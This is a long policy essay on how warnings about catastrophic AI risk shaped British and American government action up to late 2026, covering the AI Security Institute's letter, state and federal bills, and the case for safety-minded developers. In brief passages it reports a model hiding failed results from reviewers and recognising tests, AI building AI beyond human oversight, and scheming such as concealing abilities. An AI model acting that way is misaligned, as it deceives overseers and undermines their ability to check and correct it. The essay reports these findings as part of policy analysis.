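By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed a statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI. It described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asked ministers to deliver the binding regulation they had promised. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence, including whether Britain should seek an international moratorium. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had gone further and called on Britain to lead negotiations for a prohibition. It cited the institute as a reason other countries might listen.

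These politicians risked little by signing a statement, and ministers did not change course. The institute's own findings produced faster results. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. Ministers then sent business leaders an open letter about the threat, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). This is an unusually clear case of a warning leading to a government decision, although ministers decided only to pass the warning on to businesses.

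Shortly before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for the United States and China to agree on international guardrails for AI, with Britain as the convenor. She wrote in an essay for the think tank Chatham House that nuclear agreements came only after Hiroshima, and that the world could not wait for "an AI equivalent".

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Cooper suggested. The Baruch Plan failed despite scientists' early warnings and the destruction of Hiroshima, so neither a warning nor a disaster guarantees that rivals will agree. Cooper also expected the United States to retreat from its role as a global referee, which would make her proposal harder to achieve.

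The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* notes another possible motive for Cooper's essay. Labour politicians were positioning themselves for a Burnham government, and reports had named David Miliband as her likely successor. The essay is therefore weak evidence of how much she feared AI.

Pressure grew after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" when MPs questioned him about Evan Hubinger's warning. The *Financial Times* had also reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 23 September Burnham announced he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue global AI rules. He said governments, not companies, should take the biggest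 decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less eager to legislate. On the same day, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

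A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it can still train on material it owns or has licensed. A shortage of data centres isn't a ban either, especially when the government is trying to attract more of them. Even a real British ban would not protect Britain from a system built in California.

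### The letter of 29 November

On Friday 27 November 2026, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, and officials took some of its services offline. On Saturday, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about their research and the pace of progress. On Sunday, he received a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors. The institute published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023.

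The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The directors said companies were already using AI to develop their next models, and cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. In passages quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they said AI systems might increasingly build other highly capable AI systems just as people became less able to monitor them.

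Test results also supported the institute's concern. It found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being examined, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone, which once doubled every eight months, was doubling every five months or less by February, according to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026).

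The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in automating its own development. Their central conclusion was that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but they added that they "remain highly uncertain" about that too. They gave no probability of catastrophe. The institute's accompanying *Technical primer* said there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

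On Monday 30 November Burnham read these passages, hedges included, to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed that remark to the letter, but the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows it was Burnham's own. He also said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", but insisted he didn't think "all is doom". So a warning the institute had hedged twice became firmer within a day, first in Burnham's remarks and then in the press.

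### What Burnham decided

Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree at their summit in November 2027. He set out four principles for it:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
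4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December.

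When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham accepted that it doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

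The timetable is slow given the warning. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to introduce safeguards sooner.

This episode has a better record of who told whom than almost any other decision about catastrophic AI risk, including a dated letter, a list of calls and a public transcript. But the letter arrived only one day before the announcement, and Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in September, so he can hardly have designed the whole response overnight. He told Byrne's committee colleagues that it drew on conversations with the companies, the institute and other leaders, and that some people in the companies thought intervention was needed (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The letter probably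 refined an existing plan and gave Burnham an official source to quote.

The cyberattack explains some of the rest. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and any government would want better defences after that. But hacking alone gave the government little reason to talk about AI building its own successors, and that part of the speech is hard to explain without the warnings from the institute and the companies.

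The decisions required little of the government or companies. The Budget had already put another £500 million towards cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That money therefore wasn't a response to the letter, and only part of it concerns loss of control. A Cabinet committee and a diplomatic proposal take up ministers' time but don't force companies to do anything.

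### Why expertise and diplomacy came before law

Twelve days before Burnham spoke, Byrne's committee published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and identified ten gaps. Several correspond closely to the principles that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

| Principle of the Manchester Compact | Related gaps in Britain's own rules |
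|---|---|
| People can control AI and intervene | No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment; too few controls on training and on use inside companies |
| Developers are open about risks | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
| Dangerous tools stay away from bad actors | Too few safeguards before the release of models that nobody can recall |

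Part of the explanation is that paying for research and seeking an international agreement are sensible responses to a danger believed to be uncertain and mostly abroad. Most of the companies that could lose control of a very capable system are American or Chinese, so a British law could not stop them from training one. An institute is also much easier to create than a law, because Sunak could set one up inside a government department without asking Parliament to define an unacceptable risk.

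That reasoning doesn't explain why Britain lacks the more limited powers on the committee's list. Developers want to sell their models in Britain, and Parliament could make incident reports and access for testers a condition of doing so. The EU already demands documents from the same American companies and can fine them. Because the EU's market is much larger, companies could more believably threaten to leave Britain than Europe. But companies that already produce safety documents for Brussels could send much the same ones to London with little extra work.

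Dependence on those companies also makes ministers cautious. The institute sees new models because developers choose to show them, and they might show it less if the government threatened them with fines. The report that Anthropic had withheld a model shows how little protection this arrangement offers, and is a good argument for a legal right of access. The stronger deterrent to legislation may be the US government, since the Guardian linked the bill's delay to Trump's administration rather than to any threat by a company.

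Ministers also see AI as a source of growth. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and concludes that these gains require public trust, which safety rules would help to build. A minister who accepted that argument could favour both growth and a bill, but the government has put off new rules. On 20 November it answered a different committee's request for AI legislation by stressing the role of existing regulators, much as Sunak's government had in March 2023.

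Britain's wish to lead helps explain why the diplomacy continued under governments of both parties. Bletchley gave Britain a prominent place in a field where it has few frontier developers, and Burnham credited Sunak with founding an institute that Burnham called "a global asset". International leadership brings prestige without requiring a vote in Parliament or a dispute with an investor. The compact would probably be more persuasive if British law already required incident reports and independent checks, because other governments could see that Britain was willing to accept the burden itself.

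Sunak's argument for waiting has also become weaker. He said in 2023 that Britain should understand AI before regulating it. Three years later, the institute he set up can measure how often a model conceals its failures, and its directors say nobody has a reliable method of control. Ministers can still reasonably argue about what a law should contain, but they now have experts who can help write it.

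The compact would also need support from Trump, who dismissed the idea of international guardrails in September. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the British institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year. That is around an eighth of the British budget, even though the United States has legal authority over most of the Western companies Britain is trying to check.

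## How the United States adopted, dropped and reopened catastrophic-risk policy

Britain's AI institute survived a change of governing party. The United States is a harder test of whether expert warnings shape policy, because in January 2025 a president took office who disagreed with his predecessor about AI, while experts kept giving much the same warnings. The test is imperfect because AI models, industry lobbying and Chinese competition also changed over the same period.

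### Biden's 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers of very large models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft and their safety test results, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model.

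The order gave three examples of what a dangerous model might do: help non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Much of the rest of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers.

In May 2023 Biden told the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen faked images of himself and heard cloned voices. Reed added that Biden had found plenty more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he watched at Camp David. These accounts help explain why the president wanted an order, but not why it covered pathogens and huge training runs.

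That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key part in drafting the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked in Biden's White House. These ties are much better evidence than the film that belief in catastrophic risk influenced the reporting rules. But the rules were politically easy for Biden, since the leading developers had already promised in July to test their models and share information about the risks.

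### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. For a typical language model the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold. Outside researchers thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

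Officials used computing power as a proxy for danger because nobody knew how to measure danger directly, especially before a model existed. Developers can calculate in advance how many operations training will take. Models trained with more computing power had also generally been more capable. Few companies could afford enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the rule did not apply to small ones.

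However, the number of operations is at best a rough guide to danger. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The computing needed for a given level of performance also falls as developers improve their methods, halving about every eight months according to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the order's general threshold. The order required the commerce secretary to keep the threshold up to date, but it was still 10^26 when the order ended.

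### The change of president

Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He did so on 20 January 2025, although experts were no less worried about AI's risks than before. Nine days later, Yoshua Bengio and about 100 others published the scientific report that governments had asked for at the Bletchley summit, which covered biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control.

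Party politics is the simplest explanation for the revocation. Trump's opponent, Biden, had issued the order, and it combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules on discrimination that Republicans disliked. In their 2024 platform, Republicans accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Industry pressure probably strengthened Trump's commitment, but Marc Andreessen, who complained loudly about Biden's AI policy, endorsed Trump only in July 2024, seven months after Trump promised to revoke the order. Alarm about the Chinese company DeepSeek can't have been the cause, because the company released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order.

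In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a new industry, and suggested that established companies might want safety rules to hold back their competitors. He also said that not all safety concerns should be dismissed.

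The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, shows which concerns it kept.

| Danger | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developers report test results; buyers with federal funding use DNA suppliers that screen orders | Government tests models; institutions with federal funding use DNA suppliers that screen orders |
| Cyberattacks | Developers report test results | Government tests models and shares warnings with industry |
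| Loss of control | Evading human control is one of the dangers that make a model reportable | Government funds research into understanding and controlling AI, mainly to make it reliable |
| Discrimination and misinformation | Agencies issue guidance | Government removes misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk |

Concern about misuse survived the change better than concern about loss of control. Biological attacks and hacking require a human enemy, so a government that worries mainly about enemies can take them seriously without believing anything about superintelligence. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The biggest loss was developers' duty to report to the government, because the government now depended on developers agreeing to tests.

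The plan's title was *Winning the Race*, and Trump wanted "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rivalry with China doesn't explain the difference between the two presidents, because Biden also wanted a lead and had restricted chip exports to get one. But he thought the government could pursue that lead while requiring safety reports.

### California's veto and its second attempt

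Without a federal law, California mattered most, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced a bill called SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that the model helped someone make or use
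- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so it clearly grew out of fears of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress. Opponents argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers can't control what others do with them.

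Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data.

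The first objection is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power. The second is weaker because it concerns a different problem, which a law against mass casualties doesn't also have to fix. A California State Assembly committee analysis distinguishes frontier models from simpler systems that help make decisions about jobs or health care. Those simpler systems can discriminate because their historical data is biased.

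Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the size of the models is very unlikely to have been his decisive objection to the first bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
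| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a plan for managing the risk and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

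The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest fine equals about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. But the law explicitly covers a model that escapes its developer's control, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, although his party, his state and the warnings were the same both times. The main difference was how much each bill demanded of companies. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53. After the veto, Newsom had also appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency rules much like those he signed. Belief in catastrophic risk seems to have put the subject before the legislature, while industry resistance limited what the governor would accept.

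### New York and the attempts to override the states

New York went through a similar process. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban and follow California's approach. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect in January 2027.

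Many Republicans in Washington, and many AI companies, wanted to stop states from regulating AI. They argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That vote is weak evidence of fear of catastrophe, because many senators were defending state laws that protect children or musicians. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some states' broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law himself, and SB 53 came into force three weeks later.

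In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws in return for auditing frontier developers twice a year. The override in their draft Great American AI Act would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) nevertheless called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

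In July, House members from both parties took the provisions for audits and transparency reports out of the draft and put them in a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). So some members of both parties will support federal checks on frontier developers, but they disagree about whether states should have to give up their own rules in exchange.

### The Trump administration takes two models offline

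The Trump administration returned to catastrophic-risk policy in June 2026, though it said little about extinction. It set up a voluntary review that can give officials up to 30 days of early access to new models. Scribner reports that the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline that month, and later let Mythos return in a limited form with added safeguards.

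Biden's order had never made a company withdraw a model. The demand for safeguards suggests that officials feared misuse, which fits the priorities of the 2025 plan. Politics may have played a part too, since Trump was publicly attacking Anthropic's chief executive by September. Whatever its motives, the government intervened against a particular product despite opposing regulation in principle.

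Congress was busier but decided less. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Some came directly from people who expect catastrophe. Representative Brad Sherman of California developed one in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Few bills have such a well-documented link to a belief, although introducing a bill takes a member of Congress almost no effort.

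Some of this activity has been bipartisan. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. It covers loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as hiding abilities from human operators, and would have officials consider nationalisation in the most extreme cases (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that tests before release can't find every danger, and wanted developers to report incidents afterwards as well. The bill only partly addresses this, through annual updates to Congress (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

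### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his resignation can't have prompted it. The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to have done so, since Sanders cited it in the announcement, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. But Sanders was already concerned in March, when he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The first finding in his draft, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), was that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophe.

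The full bill followed on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department in advance and get its approval before release. Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

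The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is a lower bar than the term usually implies. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

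The bill goes further by banning any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describe a bill to ban AI superintelligence. It would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would make existing products illegal, because the sponsors' press release said today's models can already hack into computers and automate research.

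The objection is strong because models have already deceived people in tests, and the bill's ban on possession could apply to someone who had merely downloaded one. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs, but banning every system with one of these traits would be hard to reconcile with that. The sponsors have the usual precautionary reason for acting early, but they could act just as early by setting measurable thresholds for each trait, based, for example, on how much a model speeds up research. Regulators would then have to keep revising the thresholds.

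Some people who share the sponsors' fear also thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill has not become law, and it never had much chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

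### AI money in the midterm elections

The AI industry tried to help elect a friendlier Congress in November 2026. Its money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum. A rival network, Public First (not the polling firm of that name), wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

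Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Paying for a campaign to regulate your own business looks like evidence that you believe in catastrophic risk, though Anthropic could also gain if rules it already follows became binding on its competitors.

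The most expensive contest was a June Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation.

After that race, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its other general-election money on safe seats, where the candidate would probably have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data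 Center Darline".

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. About $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, so that record is a poor measure of what AI money achieved. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their close races, in a bad election for Republicans generally. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

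Voters sent their clearest message on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. People can oppose data centres without worrying about extinction, so the results don't give the new majority a clear mandate on superintelligence. Spending on losing campaigns may still weaken the industry, because politicians have less reason to fear a super PAC that loses close races.

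The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. Casar is now seeking Republican votes. On 6 November, a day after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. He later said a "skinny bill" on that alone might attract Republicans. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, but a skinny bill would need a careful definition. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, so a loosely worded ban could forbid much of what Anthropic's researchers already do.

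## Why companies that fear catastrophe still build advanced AI

A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict the research of many people who want AI development to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but signing didn't commit them to stop work. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

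### The argument for a careful developer

The usual defence of building a technology that one fears goes like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier would build it more safely than its rivals.
3. Its presence would also improve other companies' practices and governments' rules.
4. Its presence would not speed up everyone's progress much.
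5. Careful people should therefore run or join a frontier developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both started from versions of this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI called for a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In its 2018 charter, the company added that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

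Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear late, but see that as a reason not to build them.

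In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his hope of influencing other companies a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies is easier to check than this claim. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write similar policies. The other companies may also have been anticipating regulation, but Anthropic's example probably helped.

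The problem with the claim that a careful developer would be safer than its rivals is that so many founders have believed it of themselves. Musk and Altman, who distrusted Google, co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei's group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new company was supposed to be more trustworthy than the existing ones, but they can't all be the safest, and each new competitor makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence whatever the others do.

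The claim about speed is weaker still. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He adds that Anthropic doesn't have to lead, because a company in second place can also influence the rest, though less strongly, as Amodei concedes.

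OpenAI is the clearest example of acceleration. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Microsoft and Google hurried to put chatbots into their products. Anthropic had trained a version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022, but kept it for safety research and released it only in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up an early position in a huge market. Yet within weeks of the release, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

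### How a small acceleration can cancel the benefit

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that without a careful developer, superintelligence would arrive in ten years with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A careful developer would have a 50% chance of building it first, and its system would carry a 24% risk. Each extra year of preparation, including safety research and new laws, would lower the risk by three percentage points, whoever builds it first.

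| Situation | Risk if a careless developer wins | Risk if the careful developer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful developer | 30% | – | 30% |
| A careful developer joins | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| It joins, and everyone gets there a year sooner | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| It joins, everyone gets there two years sooner | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| It joins, everyone gets there a year sooner, and rivals copy some of its safety practices | 29% | 27% | 28% |

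Shortening a ten-year race by one year is enough to cancel the whole benefit of the safer developer. In general, joining lowers the risk only if

*qd* + (1 − *q*)*n* > *ha*

where *q* is the chance that the careful developer wins, *d* the amount by which its system is safer, *n* the improvement in its rivals' systems, *h* the benefit of each extra year of preparation and *a* the number of years lost.

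Whether a careful developer does more good than harm by building quickly depends heavily on how much safer it is than its competitors. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and 60% if a competitor does. With that 20-point gap, the developer in the example could bring superintelligence forward by three years and still do more good than harm. Nobody has measured such a gap, and a company's employees have reasons to overestimate it.

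The commenter was discussing whether Anthropic should stop now, which is a different decision from whether to found it. Stopping would not undo any acceleration Anthropic has already caused, so someone could think the company should never have existed and still want it to continue.

### Promises to stop at a danger level

Managers at a careful developer could persuade themselves to accept more danger with each new model. Conditional commitments are meant to prevent this. In these policies, a company promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches a stated level of danger.

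Anthropic modeled the graded safety levels in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on those used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need tighter security and better barriers to misuse. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded risks from low to critical and barred the company from developing a model further if its risk stayed critical despite safeguards.

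Such policies let people who disagree about p(doom) agree in advance on what evidence should make them stop. But the company chooses the danger levels, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. Both companies have weakened some of their promises:

| Promise | Later change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: delay only if Anthropic leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |
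| Anthropic, 2024: protect more dangerous models from theft by most attackers | May 2025: exclude some sophisticated insiders, days before first applying the standard |
| OpenAI, July 2023: spend 20% of the computing power it then had on controlling superintelligence, over four years | May 2024: dissolve the team in charge of the work |
| OpenAI, December 2023: release only models whose remaining risk is medium or lower | April 2025: allow weaker requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

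Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the February 2026 change by telling *Time* that stopping alone while competitors went ahead would help nobody. This repeats the argument for having a careful developer in the race. If others will build superintelligence anyway, such a developer has reason to join and to stay, so a promise to stop alone was always likely to give way once keeping it would hurt the company.

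Some uses of these policies have not favoured the companies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI's revised framework requires safeguards for models at the critical level during development as well as before release. That requirement became relevant in August 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

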